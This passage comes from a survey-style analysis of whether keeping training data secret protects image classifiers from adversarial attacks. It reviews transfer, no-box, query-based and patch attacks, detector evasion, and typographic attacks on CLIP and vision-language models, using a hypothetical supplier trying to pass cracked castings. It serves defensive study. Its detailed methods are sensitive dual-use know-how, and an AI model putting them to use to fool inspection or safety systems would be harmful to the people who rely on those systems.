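Results varied widely around the averages: on ResNet-101, the new attack caused errors on 95% of pictures in one task but 11% in another. The transformer was the most vulnerable network, although a different attack that used no training images had failed on the transformer DeiT3. Transformers are therefore not generally resistant to universal perturbations, but the two experiments used different networks, training methods and pixel limits.

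An attack can be weak against the public network and still work well on private ones. On ResNet-101, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' method fooled the public network on 88% of ImageNet pictures but averaged only 44% on the private tasks. The simplest version of Ban and Dong's attack fooled the public network on 37% of ImageNet pictures and reached 67% on the private tasks. Attacks on the middle layers worked best against the public network, while attacks on the first layer worked best after fine-tuning, as Ban and Dong's measurements of the weights would suggest.

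*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) went further and gave the attacker neither the encoder's training pictures nor those of the private task. The encoders it attacked were public networks that turn pictures into features without labelling them. The developer seems to have frozen the encoder in the main tests and trained only a new classifier on top, since the researchers treat full fine-tuning as a separate defence.

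The attack trains a generator to produce one pattern that moves each picture's features away from their original values. Even a large change in features can leave a picture among others of its own category, so the attack also changes fine texture, the rapid differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Networks rely heavily on texture, which gives the attacker some guidance without labels.

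An attacker used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, to train a generator that makes adversarial patches. The attacker then tested a patch on encoders that had been trained on ImageNet and adapted to traffic signs, without using any traffic signs or ImageNet pictures to make it. Across fourteen encoders, each trained by a different method, the patch succeeded between 91% and 99% of the time. It covered only 3% of the picture, but it was always in the bottom right corner, and the researchers never printed it.

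Their results also show that withholding the private dataset would not have protected encoders trained on ImageNet and adapted to CIFAR-10. Perturbations made with pictures from CIFAR-10, the private task's own dataset, succeeded 80% of the time on average, compared with 85% for those made with ImageNet pictures. Patches succeeded 90% of the time with either dataset.

In the reverse setup, where encoders were trained on CIFAR-10 and adapted to ImageNet, perturbations made with the private task's pictures did better, by 88% to 80%. But ImageNet pictures beat CIFAR-10 pictures in most of the pairings, so their greater variety may matter more than whether they match the task.

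The castings supplier still couldn't count on these patches, because only the label "sound" would help it. On tasks with ten equally common categories, the patches' success rates were close to 90%, which is what one would expect if a patch gave nearly every picture the same label. The attacker doesn't choose that label, because it depends on the private last layer.

The four main studies gave the attacker different help, as the table shows.

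| Study | Frozen layers | Did the attacker know the backbone? | Attacker's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | From none to all but the last | Yes, or identified it with queries | Test pictures from the private task |
| Rezaei and Liu | All but the last in the main tests | Yes | None needed |
| Ban and Dong | Apparently none | Yes | ImageNet, which had trained the backbone |
| Zhou, Hu and colleagues | Apparently the whole encoder in the main tests | Yes in the main tests | CIFAR-10 or ImageNet |

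### Newer encoders and targeted attacks

Many developers now start from CLIP, a family of encoders trained on captioned pictures. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents a way to compute universal perturbations on CLIP models and claims that they transfer across data, domains, models and tasks. If that claim holds for a company's classifier, an attacker would not need to know exactly which encoder the company used.

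The supplier needs the classifier to give a particular label. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) notes that most earlier attacks of this kind on pretrained encoders counted any change in the output as a success, and proposes one that makes the output match a chosen target. Wang and colleagues had already made targeted attacks, but they computed a separate change for each picture. A targeted universal attack, which applies the same change to every picture, would be closer to what the supplier needs, though he would still have to turn it into a sticker.

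### Fine-tuning every layer

A developer could try to prevent these attacks by fine-tuning every layer on the private photographs. This seems to have worked well for the flower classifier, on which only 1.1% of targeted attacks succeeded. But Wang and colleagues also followed a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch to build two classifiers that distinguish ants from bees, both based on the public network ResNet-18. Targeted attacks succeeded 88.0% of the time against the classifier whose copied layers were frozen and 87.4% of the time against the one whose layers were all fine-tuned.

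They suspect that the tutorial's training was too short and its adjustments too small to change the weights much. The ants-and-bees task was also easier to attack than the flower task because, with only two categories, every error gives the attacker the label he wants. Even so, customers can learn very little about security from a developer's claim to have fine-tuned the whole network unless the developer also measures how much the network changed.

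Longer training may not give enough protection either. In one of Ban and Dong's tests, a classifier labelled 55% of perturbed pictures correctly after five passes through its training set. By the nineteenth pass, that figure had fallen to 29%, although accuracy on unaltered pictures had risen by 1.6 percentage points. Zhou, Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned whole encoders, and their attack still performed very well. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to give more protection against attacks that copy late features than against attacks on early layers or texture.

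Fine-tuning more layers also requires enough data. With 50 photographs of each face, Wang and colleagues got 97.7% accuracy when they fine-tuned only the last layer, but 19.1% when they fine-tuned two more. The castings company is probably better placed to fine-tune more layers, because its pictures look so unlike those in ImageNet. On flowers, which also differed considerably from the backbone's original task, fine-tuning every layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for the last layer only, so the company may want to fine-tune every layer even if accuracy is its only concern.

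### Hiding the backbone

The company could also refuse to say which public network it used. Wang and colleagues found a way to identify the network when the classifier's backbone is frozen. For each candidate network, the attacker makes a picture for which that network's features are all zero. If the classifier uses that network, its private last layer gets no information from the picture and returns nearly equal scores for every category. If it uses another network, the features are not zero and the scores vary widely.

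The researchers measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes and which is zero when all values are equal. In tests on seven classifiers, it was at most 0.058 when the attacker had guessed the right network and at least 0.443 when the guess was wrong. Ten pictures per candidate network were enough to tell the difference. The method could even distinguish two releases of Google's Inception-V3.

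This works only if the attacker can submit his own pictures and see the scores. It would not help the castings supplier, who learns only whether the company accepts a part. It also failed on the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, where fine-tuning had changed some or all of the copied layers.

A wrong guess about the backbone weakened Huan and colleagues' attack, but it may not stop every attacker. Zhou, Hu and colleagues report that their perturbations transferred well between encoders trained on different data and with different methods. However, they tested only encoders with the ResNet-18 architecture, and a company's unknown backbone might have a different architecture from the attacker's.

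### Robust fine-tuning

The developer can force the features to change rather than rely on ordinary fine-tuning to change them. Wang and colleagues retrained their classifiers to label the private photographs correctly while keeping their features at least a set distance from the public network's. In the notation used earlier, this deliberately makes $r$ large. They also tried deleting random pixels from each input image and taking a majority vote over three attempts. The table gives percentages before and after each defence.

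| Defence | Task | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Targeted attack success | Untargeted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels | Faces | 98.6 → 91.4 | 92.6 → 30.3 | 100 → 92.5 |
| Moving features away | Faces | 98.6 → 95.7 | 92.6 → 30.9 | 100 → 91.5 |
| Moving features away | Irises | 88.3 → 91.0 | 100 → 12.6 | 100 → 94.8 |

Moving the features away from those of the public model stopped most targeted attacks and prevented the attacker from identifying the backbone, with modest drawbacks. Retraining the face classifier took about two hours instead of several minutes, and the iris classifier became more accurate. But most untargeted attacks still succeeded, so a developer who has to prevent every kind of error would gain little.

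Keeping the photographs secret gives some protection here. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker without them cannot repeat the retraining and recover the new weights. They did not test an attacker who retrained the public network on similar photographs of his own, as the castings supplier could. He would not get the company's exact weights, but he might get features close enough to be useful for an attack.

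Making the public encoder itself more robust helped less. Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that adversarial training of the encoder slightly weakened their perturbations but had no effect on their patches. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) argues that existing defences struggle because the private images differ from those used to train the encoder and the encoder's weights are sensitive to change. Most companies that download an encoder neither control nor know how it was trained. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) seeks a defence that they can apply during fine-tuning.

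*Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey by Rezaei and Liu, concludes that the most effective defence is to make the feature extractor considerably different from the public one. Secret photographs can help if there are enough of them to retrain the whole network and the training changes its features. They help most against an attacker who needs the classifier to output one particular label, has no similar photographs and can't query the classifier. If the company freezes the backbone, its photographs shape only the last layer, and several of these attacks succeed about nine times in ten without access to the photographs.

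The castings company can test which situation it is in before an attack. It can compute patches on the public backbone, targeting both the early layers and the late features, and paste them into its own photographs of cracked castings. If the finished classifier passes many of these castings as sound, an outsider who downloads the same backbone could probably get the same result.

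## Attacks with neither the model nor its data

Suppose the castings company trained its classifier from random weights instead of a public backbone, runs it on a server at head office and has never described the architecture. The supplier has neither the weights nor any of the 12,000 photographs, so secrecy should protect this company if it protects anyone.

A lot then depends on whether the supplier can send pictures to the classifier and read its answers. If he cannot, he has to prepare his attack without testing it on the classifier.

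### A surrogate trained on twenty pictures

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* gives the attacker at most 20 pictures from two categories, including the one he wants to alter. An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures mostly memorises them. Perturbations computed on such a classifier lowered the average accuracy of the eight ImageNet networks tested in the paper only from 88% to 81%.

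The researchers used auto-encoders instead. An auto-encoder has two halves, an encoder that turns a picture into a list of features and a decoder that draws a picture from those features. Normally its task is to redraw the picture it received. The researchers set it harder tasks, such as turning a rotated picture upright or reassembling four shuffled tiles. The most successful task used the labels. They chose one picture from each category as a prototype, and trained the auto-encoder to draw that prototype whenever it received any picture from the category:

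$$\min\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i))-x^{(y_i)}\big\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ pictures, $y_i$ is its category (0 or 1), and $x^{(y_i)}$ is that category's prototype. For example, the supplier could photograph ten sound castings and ten cracked ones. His auto-encoder would have to produce the same picture of a sound casting for every sound one, and the same picture of a cracked casting for every cracked one. To do this, it must learn some difference between the two groups. The researchers' auto-encoders sorted 73% of new pictures into the right category, compared with 64% to 68% for ordinary classifiers trained on equally few pictures.

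To attack a picture, the program changes the picture's pixels so that the drawing moves away from the correct prototype and towards the other category's. A further step pushes the encoder's features in the same direction. The attacker then submits the altered picture to the target, hoping that it fools the target too.

The table gives the average percentage accuracy of the eight ImageNet networks under two limits on how much each pixel's value could change, on a scale of 0 to 255.

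| Surrogate | Limit of 25.5 | Limit of 20.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 20 pictures | 81.3 | 81.6 |
| Auto-encoder that redraws its input | 57.8 | 65.1 |
| Auto-encoder that turns pictures upright | 45.4 | 53.4 |
| Auto-encoder that draws prototypes | 31.3 | 43.1 |
| Public ResNet-50, 1.2 million pictures | 36.3 | 39.2 |

At the larger limit, attacks built from 20 pictures worked better than attacks built from a network trained on the targets' own 1.2 million. At the smaller limit, they worked slightly worse. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers appear to have applied the extra step only to surrogates trained on small sets. Both limits also allow large changes. A change of 25.5 is a tenth of the distance from black to white, and the researchers acknowledge that their altered pictures can show visible ripples at that strength.

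The researchers also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity recogniser. They trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. The recogniser's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40% at the larger limit and to 33.67% at the smaller one. With a surrogate trained on millions of faces, it fell to 14.29% and 21.85%, respectively.

The attackers did not have Clarifai's training files, but anyone can find ten pictures of a celebrity's face. The castings supplier can likewise get pictures of castings, because he makes them. But this attack, like others that use faint perturbations, requires access to the image file, which he does not have. He would also need to train a new surrogate for each kind of picture he wanted to alter.

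### One layer trained on a thousand pictures

Sun and colleagues found that auto-encoders were not necessary. They trained a small ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures from outside the targets' training set, about one for each category. It labelled only 2.4% of new pictures correctly. They kept only its first layer and attacked that layer.

This can work because a network needs few pictures to learn the edges and textures that its first layer detects. The attacker picks a guide picture from another category and alters his own picture until the two produce similar first-layer features. His layer is still only roughly like the target's, so the researchers added a safeguard:

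$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\;\;\max_{\|\Delta_s\|\le\tau,\;\|\Delta_g\|\le\tau}\; d\big(\varphi(x_g+\Delta_g),\,\varphi(x'+\Delta_s)\big)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ the altered one, $x_g$ the guide picture, $\varphi$ the surrogate's first layer and $d$ the distance between two sets of features. An error in the first layer's weights has much the same effect as a small disturbance to the picture. The program therefore looks for the disturbances $\Delta_s$ and $\Delta_g$, no larger than $\tau$, that pull the features furthest apart, and chooses an $x'$ whose features stay close to the guide picture's even under those disturbances.

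The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, of seven ImageNet networks. They labelled 67.0% of the unaltered pictures correctly. All four attacks used the same basic search method.

| What the attacker used | Limit of 25.5 | Limit of 12.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, 1,000 pictures | 50.3 | 58.8 |
| First layer, 1,000 pictures | 26.7 | 47.6 |
| First layer with the safeguard | 17.4 | 42.6 |
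| Whole network, full training set | 14.3 | 23.7 |

Sun and colleagues stress that their attack came within about three points of one with the complete training data, but that was at the larger perturbation limit. At half that limit, the gap was 19 points. In both studies, the target's training data helped the attacker more when the limit was smaller. Secrecy therefore gave these networks some protection against fainter perturbations but very little against strong ones. Patches have no limit on pixel values, so secrecy may do little against them either, though neither study tested any.

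Removing the labels from the 1,000 pictures made almost no difference, raising the targets' accuracy from 17.4% to 18.1%. Sun and colleagues also tried a surrogate trained on STL-10, which they treat as data from a different source, and the targets' accuracy fell to 16.0%. However, STL-10's pictures come from ImageNet, so this result is only weak evidence of how an attacker with truly different photographs would do.

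Against a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, the first-layer attack did more harm than the surrogate trained on the full ImageNet set, despite using a thousandth of the data. The ResNet-50 labelled 42% of unaltered pictures correctly. The first-layer attack lowered this to 26%, while the ImageNet surrogate lowered it only to 38%. Sun and colleagues leave the reason for future work.

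### A pattern of rings

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that uses no surrogate model. The attacker draws a pattern with ordinary plotting software and combines it with the photograph.

The attack exploits the early layers' sensitivity to fine detail. In a test with one picture, about three quarters of the early filters in Inception-v3 responded more to detailed regions than to plain ones. An attacker who swaps a picture's detail for something irrelevant should therefore disturb everything that follows. The attack is a single line of arithmetic:

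$$x^{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x * G + \lambda\,(x^p - x^p * G)\big)$$

The operation $*\,G$ blurs a picture, so $x*G$ is the photograph without its fine detail. The pattern $x^p$ consists of small tiles, each filled with concentric circles. Subtracting the pattern's blurred version from it leaves only its fine detail, and $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls the strength of that detail. The clip then brings every pixel back to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, so some of the photograph's fine detail survives.

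| Targets | Limit out of 255 | Average success, % | Range across networks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet networks | 25.5 | 98.13 | 93.6 to 99.6 |
| The same ten networks | 16 | 88.67 | 70.3 to 98.3 |
| Nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft | 10 | 38.85 | 24.5 to 65.0 |

For the ImageNet networks, the researchers used only pictures that all ten already labelled correctly, so every error came from the attack. The headline figure of 98.13% depends on the largest of the three limits. The bottom row changes both the limit and the targets, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

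This attacker needs only the picture he wants to alter and access to the file. The researchers, however, chose the shape, density and size of the rings by testing them on the same ten networks whose results they report. A later attacker can copy those settings, but he can't know whether they suit a classifier of castings. The bird, car and aircraft classifiers are a fairer test, because the researchers kept most of the settings they had chosen on ImageNet. On those classifiers, the rings did about as well as the generator from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, which needed a surrogate network and 1.2 million ImageNet pictures for training. The rings succeeded 39% of the time, and the generator succeeded 36% or 48% of the time, depending on the surrogate.

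The researchers used larger tiles against hardened networks because trials had shown that these worked better. The attack fooled three adversarially trained networks between 48% and 62% of the time. Against three networks with a stronger defence, which filters noise out of the features, it raised the error rate by only about five or six percentage points over the level on unaltered pictures.

The attacker also cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives. ResNet-152 labeled 76% of the pictures it got wrong "shower curtain", apparently because shower curtains often have repeated circles. A castings classifier might well mistake a field of small rings for porosity, which would get the part rejected anyway.

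### Clouds, marble and a handwritten word

Graphic artists have long used formulas to produce textures such as cloud and marble. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019) added these textures faintly to whole photographs. A single texture fooled a network on up to 90% of a dataset. The textures look somewhat like the universal perturbations that other researchers had computed from network weights, which may be why they work. Each formula has only a few settings, such as how coarse or wavy the texture is, so an attacker who can query the target can search them quickly. Co and colleagues needed fewer than ten queries on average for each successful attack.

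Like the rings, these textures have to cover the whole picture and cause whatever error is easiest to produce. Another attack needs only a handwritten label. It works on CLIP, a model that can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the categories. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet and did not publish the collection. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. CLIP had learned to read from its training pictures, many of which contain writing. An attacker who knows this can use the attack without seeing any of those pictures.

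For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff and colleagues collected 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, and found that the words still substantially reduced the accuracy of models that combine vision and language. How badly a model did depended partly on its training data and architecture.

The handwritten label meets more of the supplier's needs than any other attack here, because it is cheap, works on a real object, and lets the attacker choose which wrong label the classifier gives. But writing "sound" on a cracked casting may not fool the company's classifier. A classifier trained from random weights on castings has probably not learned to recognize words. One built on CLIP might recognize them, but if the company replaced CLIP's written categories with its own final layer, the word "sound" would not necessarily make the classifier choose the label "sound".

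### How much of this is plain damage

Anything that degrades an image can make an untargeted attack succeed, so researchers who want to attribute an attack's success to the design of its perturbation should compare it with a crude perturbation of the same strength.

Comparisons suggest that perturbations of the whole picture succeed largely because of their design. Under the same limit as the auto-encoders, perturbations from the ordinary classifier trained on 20 pictures hardly affected the targets. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the rings with fine detail from four natural photographs, success at a limit of 16 was 26% to 39%, compared with 89% for the rings. Blurring the photograph being attacked before adding the rings contributed only about four percentage points. Since the natural detail also caused errors, some of the rings' success probably comes from damage that any busy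 texture would do.

The evidence for patches is weaker. In *BB-PATCH*, Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) built patches from a target model's outputs and cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 68% to 34%, but they do not report how much a plain square of the same size would have lowered it. That comparison is especially important for their other test, where a driver sticks a patch on a dashboard camera that watches for distracted driving. Accuracy fell from 98% to 51%, but they describe the task as a choice between safe and unsafe driving, and covering part of the view could by itself push accuracy on such a task towards chance.

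Their transfer results also look odd. A patch made on ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNet to 34.2% each, although the three started from different accuracies. Patches made on the other two networks show much the same pattern. One would expect accuracy under attack to depend at least partly on the network, so these figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

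Targeted attacks are harder to explain as damage, because covering part of an apple gives a classifier no reason to label it "iPod". The castings supplier is an exception, since a plain sticker over a crack might make the part look sound. Keeping the training photographs secret would not prevent that, and the company would do better to have its camera reject any casting with something stuck to it.

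### Letting the target supply the labels

Now suppose the company offers its inspection service to other firms over the internet, and the supplier opens an account. He still has none of the company's photographs, but he can upload his own pictures of castings and see the labels, which is nearly as useful.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* turned this into a method. The attacker has the target label a small set of pictures and trains a surrogate on them. He then alters each picture slightly, in the direction that changes the surrogate's answer fastest, and sends the altered versions to the target. The target's labels show where the surrogate's borders between categories need correcting, and he retrains it on the enlarged set. Each round doubles the set, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. With 6,400 queries, the researchers trained a surrogate for a handwritten-digit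 classifier on a commercial service. The service mislabelled 84% of the perturbed digits they computed using the surrogate.

An attacker without even a starting set of pictures can use a program to generate them. *DaST*, a 2020 paper on data-free substitute training, trains a generator alongside the surrogate. The surrogate learns to match the target's outputs, while the generator learns to produce pictures on which the surrogate and target disagree. These pictures don't need to look like anything recognizable, because they are only used to expose what the surrogate has yet to learn.

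Inventing pictures takes many more queries. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Maini and colleagues (2021) used 2 million queries to build a copy that was 99% as accurate as a classifier of house numbers. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, they used 20 million queries and the copy was 92% as accurate as the target. These percentages measure how well the copy imitates the target, not how often attacks computed on it would succeed. The query counts give a rough idea of what an attacker needs without any suitable pictures. A supplier could photograph castings with a phone, so it would not need that many queries.

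### Building a patch from labels alone

Attackers do not always need a surrogate either. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that uses the target model's answers to improve a patch directly. The attacker sees only the predicted label, without any scores, and wants one patch that makes the model mistake most pictures of one category for another.

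An attacker who sees only the labels has to find by trial and error what he could compute from the weights, which is the direction to change each pixel. The program pastes random squares onto the pictures until it finds a promising place and pattern. It then adds small random changes to the pattern and records which ones produce the wanted label. It reverses the changes that did not help and averages them with those that did, which gives a rough substitute for the gradient. The program gives more weight to pictures where it is making progress. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps its best earlier patches and sometimes resumes from a blend of two of them.

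The researchers tested every pairing of a starting category with a target label on the smaller tasks, and 200 pairings on the traffic signs. The patch covered 4.79% of the picture. The attacker had 100 pictures of the starting category and 50,000 queries. For traffic signs, the attacker had 50 pictures and 25,000 queries. The table counts pairings by the share of test pictures that received the target label.

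| Target | Pairings | Above 90% | Above 50% | 10% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90 | 7 | 25 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 90 | 12 | 26 | 42 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 90 | 4 | 34 | 16 |
| Traffic signs, MobileNet | 200 | 8 | 38 | 123 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 200 | 20 | 49 | 108 |

The attack failed on most pairings. If none of the random changes produces the wanted label, the program has nothing to guide its search. Tao and colleagues report that an attacker with the weights also had limited success on these pairings, so secrecy was not the main obstacle there. They compare the successful pairings to software vulnerabilities, where an intruder needs only one. The comparison fits an attacker who can use any successful pairing, but the castings supplier needs a specific one, cracked to sound, and can't tell in advance whether it is easy.

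The attack worked less well when the attacker had fewer pictures. With ten instead of 100, the number of CIFAR-10 pairings above 50% on ResNet-18 dropped from 25 to 12. Shrinking the patch from 7 by 7 pixels to 3 by 3 weakened the attack more, leaving only five pairings above 50%.

The researchers then trained classifiers of house numbers on two commercial services, Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. With just ten pictures and 240 queries, their patches averaged 74% on each. This seems far better than the laboratory results, where 50,000 queries got only 34 of 90 house-number pairings above 50%. The choice of pairings probably explains the difference. The researchers tried ten on each service, and all ten on Clarifai aimed at the digit 3 or 4, which were probably labels that the classifier gave readily. The researchers had also supplied the training pictures, which were public, so the test shows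 what an attacker can do without using the data, but not how a company's unusual private data would affect the result.

Even 240 queries would take the supplier 20 years if each one were a sticker on a real casting and he tried one a month. Through an online account, he could finish in an afternoon.

### The best theoretical case for secrecy

These attacks show that a certain number of queries is sometimes enough, but not that an attacker needs that many. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021) proves a lower bound, for some classifiers, on the queries an attacker needs to do about as well as someone with full access to the classifier. The bound rises with the entropy of the decision boundary, which is where the classifier switches from one label to another. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the boundary is to someone who does not know which random sample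 of training data the developer drew.

A short counting argument shows why unpredictability helps. Suppose the attacker knows the training procedure and the source of the data, but not the sample. Let $p_0$ be the chance that his best attack works if he makes no queries, and $p_q$ the chance after $q$ queries, each with $c$ possible answers. Then

$$p_q \le c^{\,q}\,p_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \ge \frac{\log(p_q/p_0)}{\log c}$$

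To see this, imagine an attacker who cannot query and instead guesses the $q$ answers at random. With probability $1/c^q$ all his guesses are correct, and he then does as well as if he had queried. His chance of success is therefore at least $p_q/c^q$, and by definition it cannot exceed $p_0$.

If the classifier answers only "accept" or "reject", then $c$ is 2. If a blind attack has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the attacker needs at least 39 queries for an even chance. For the bound to require a thousand queries, the blind attack's chance would have to be around one in $2^{1000}$. If the blind attack already works 30% of the time and the attacker wants 90%, the bound is only two queries, which is too few to protect the classifier.

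How much secrecy can help depends on $p_0$, and the attacks without queries are attempts to measure it. For strong, untargeted perturbations of the whole picture, $p_0$ is clearly high. The rings fooled ten ImageNet networks 89% of the time at a limit of 16, although their design used no training pictures. All ten networks had learned from ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't show how much decision boundaries vary from one training set to another, but that variation wouldn't help a defender if the same rings worked on nearly every network. For a small patch aimed at one label, $p_0$ is probably much lower, so secrecy could help more.

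Głuch and Urbanke obtain meaningful guarantees for two classical learning algorithms on two artificial tasks. These guarantees are hard to extend to deep networks, because a network's boundary may have high entropy, differing in many small ways from one training sample to the next, and still have the same few weaknesses every time. An attacker needs only one perturbation that crosses the boundary, and the transfer experiments described earlier suggest that networks trained on different images often have such perturbations in common.

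Several ordinary engineering choices also weaken the guarantee. Developers who fine-tune the same public backbone all start from the same weights, so their classifiers vary less with the private data. A service that reports scores as well as labels reveals more with each answer. If it reports one score to three decimal places, there are about 1,000 possible answers instead of two, and the minimum number of queries in the counting argument falls about tenfold. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that some learning algorithms are inherently more robust than others when attackers have few queries. Developers might one day choose such an algorithm for its robustness, but nobody has yet worked out the minimum number of queries for the networks in common use.

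### Rationing and watching the queries

If queries can make up for missing data, a company that relies on secrecy has to control queries too. It can charge for them, slow them down or limit each account. With a limit of 100 queries per account, an attacker would need three accounts for 240 queries, 64 for 6,400, 500 for the 50,000 in Tao and colleagues' main tests, and 200,000 for 20 million queries with invented pictures. A limit therefore works much better against an attacker with no suitable pictures than against one who has ten.

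The company can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, because an attacker refining a picture tends to send many slightly different versions of it. A detector called Blacklight reduces each incoming picture to a set of short codes and compares them with the codes of earlier pictures. It is suited to detecting attacks that refine a single picture, but Tao and colleagues tested one patch on several pictures. When they also added random noise to those pictures, Blacklight flagged only 0.2% of their queries. Their patches still succeeded 70% of the time on Clarifai.

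*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, examines three newer detectors. GWAD compares each query with the one before, because an attack program tends to change its queries in a characteristic pattern. QPA links similar queries into graphs and uses the shape of each graph to detect attacks. AdvQDet uses a specially trained version of CLIP's encoder to recognise near-copies of earlier queries, and its developers report that it typically catches an attack by the third query.

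All three detectors are vulnerable because they need a record of past queries. AdvQDet's developers estimate that storing 100 queries for each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes. QPA's developers clear its record every 24 hours to limit its size, so an attacker who knows this can stop when caught and start again the next day, perhaps from another account. Ali and colleagues also point out that AdvQDet's developers did not report its false alarm rate. That rate would matter to the castings company, whose honest customers would upload thousands of nearly identical pictures of the same part.

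The developers of all three had claimed that a leading attack on such detectors never succeeded against theirs, but Ali and colleagues found weaknesses in each and showed with their DazzlePatch attack (2026) that an attacker who adapts to a detector can often avoid it. Adding random cropping of incoming pictures reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. These detectors are not designed to stop attacks prepared without queries, such as the rings or the handwritten label, because the attacker sends nothing until the picture is ready.

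## What happened when commercial systems with private data were attacked

Most of the targets described so far were networks that researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. Commercial classifiers whose training images, weights and architecture are hidden from outsiders are more like the castings company's system. An attack built from ten photographs reduced the accuracy of one such classifier, Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, to 15%. Larger studies of commercial products have had mixed results, and failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones.

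### Four cloud services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, attacked four online image-labeling services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The researchers knew nothing about how the companies had trained their models. Amazon said it had access to billions of images daily. The services have had years to change since then, so the results are a historical baseline.

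The attackers worked with far less data. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten categories to recognise objects, and on 10,000 photographs of faces to tell men from women. They varied each surrogate's architecture and depth, whether it started from public weights, and whether its training data included distorted or perturbed copies of the pictures. These variations, combined with nine attack methods, made 180 settings. For each task, they altered the same 200 photographs in every setting, producing 36,000 altered pictures. Each pixel value could change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, enough to leave some visible noise.

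Deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult, because the services do not use ImageNet's categories and return several labels at once. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore read the labels each service gave the unaltered photographs and listed by hand which ones they would accept for each category. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which tend to return lower scores. An altered picture counted as misclassified if no acceptable label remained.

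The table gives the average results, in per cent, for the ResNet surrogates. The "wrong label appeared" column shows how often a service's answer included the same wrong label that the surrogate had given. Google did not offer gender classification.

| Service | Objects misclassified | Wrong label appeared | Women labelled men | Men labelled women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
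| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the services by these figures. The services' order changes from column to column, and the object results depend on ten categories, a handmade list of labels and thresholds that vary between services. The misclassification rates also include any pictures that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

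These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, and choosing a better method can raise the rate substantially. In the researchers' statistical analysis, the fast gradient sign method did about seven percentage points better than the average method, which would double the rate on AWS. In a separate analysis of surrogates from the VGG family, the estimated effects of that method and the best network, VGG-16, add up to about 29% on AWS, assuming the two effects do not interact.

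In the same analysis, the surrogate's training mattered little within the range tested. The choice of service accounted for 64% of the variation in object misclassification, and the attack method for another 24%. Public starting weights and enriched training pictures together accounted for about 1%. But every surrogate was trained on ImageNet photographs, so the analysis does not cover attackers with data much closer to the service's own.

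Another experiment raises doubts about how much of the damage came from transfer. The researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full tenth, and repeated this until a pattern fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. These pictures fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. Each figure is higher than the average for the computed attacks. The patterns were not pure noise, since the surrogate helped to select them, but a good part of their effect may have come from making the pictures harder to recognize.

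### What a 7% success rate is worth

A success rate of 7.1% sounds low, but someone who can keep trying may need only one success. If each try is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.071)^{30}\approx 0.89$$

An intruder who has to get past a camera only once would be satisfied with 89%, but the castings supplier would not, because he wants most of his cracked castings to pass. If he put a sticker on each of 30 cracked castings and each had a 7.1% chance of passing, he could expect about two to get through.

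The tries may not be independent either. An average of 7.1% could mean that every picture is slightly vulnerable, or that a few pictures are very vulnerable and the rest are safe. If $p$ is the chance of success per try on a particular picture, and it varies from picture to picture, then

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^n\big]\;\le\;1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^n$$

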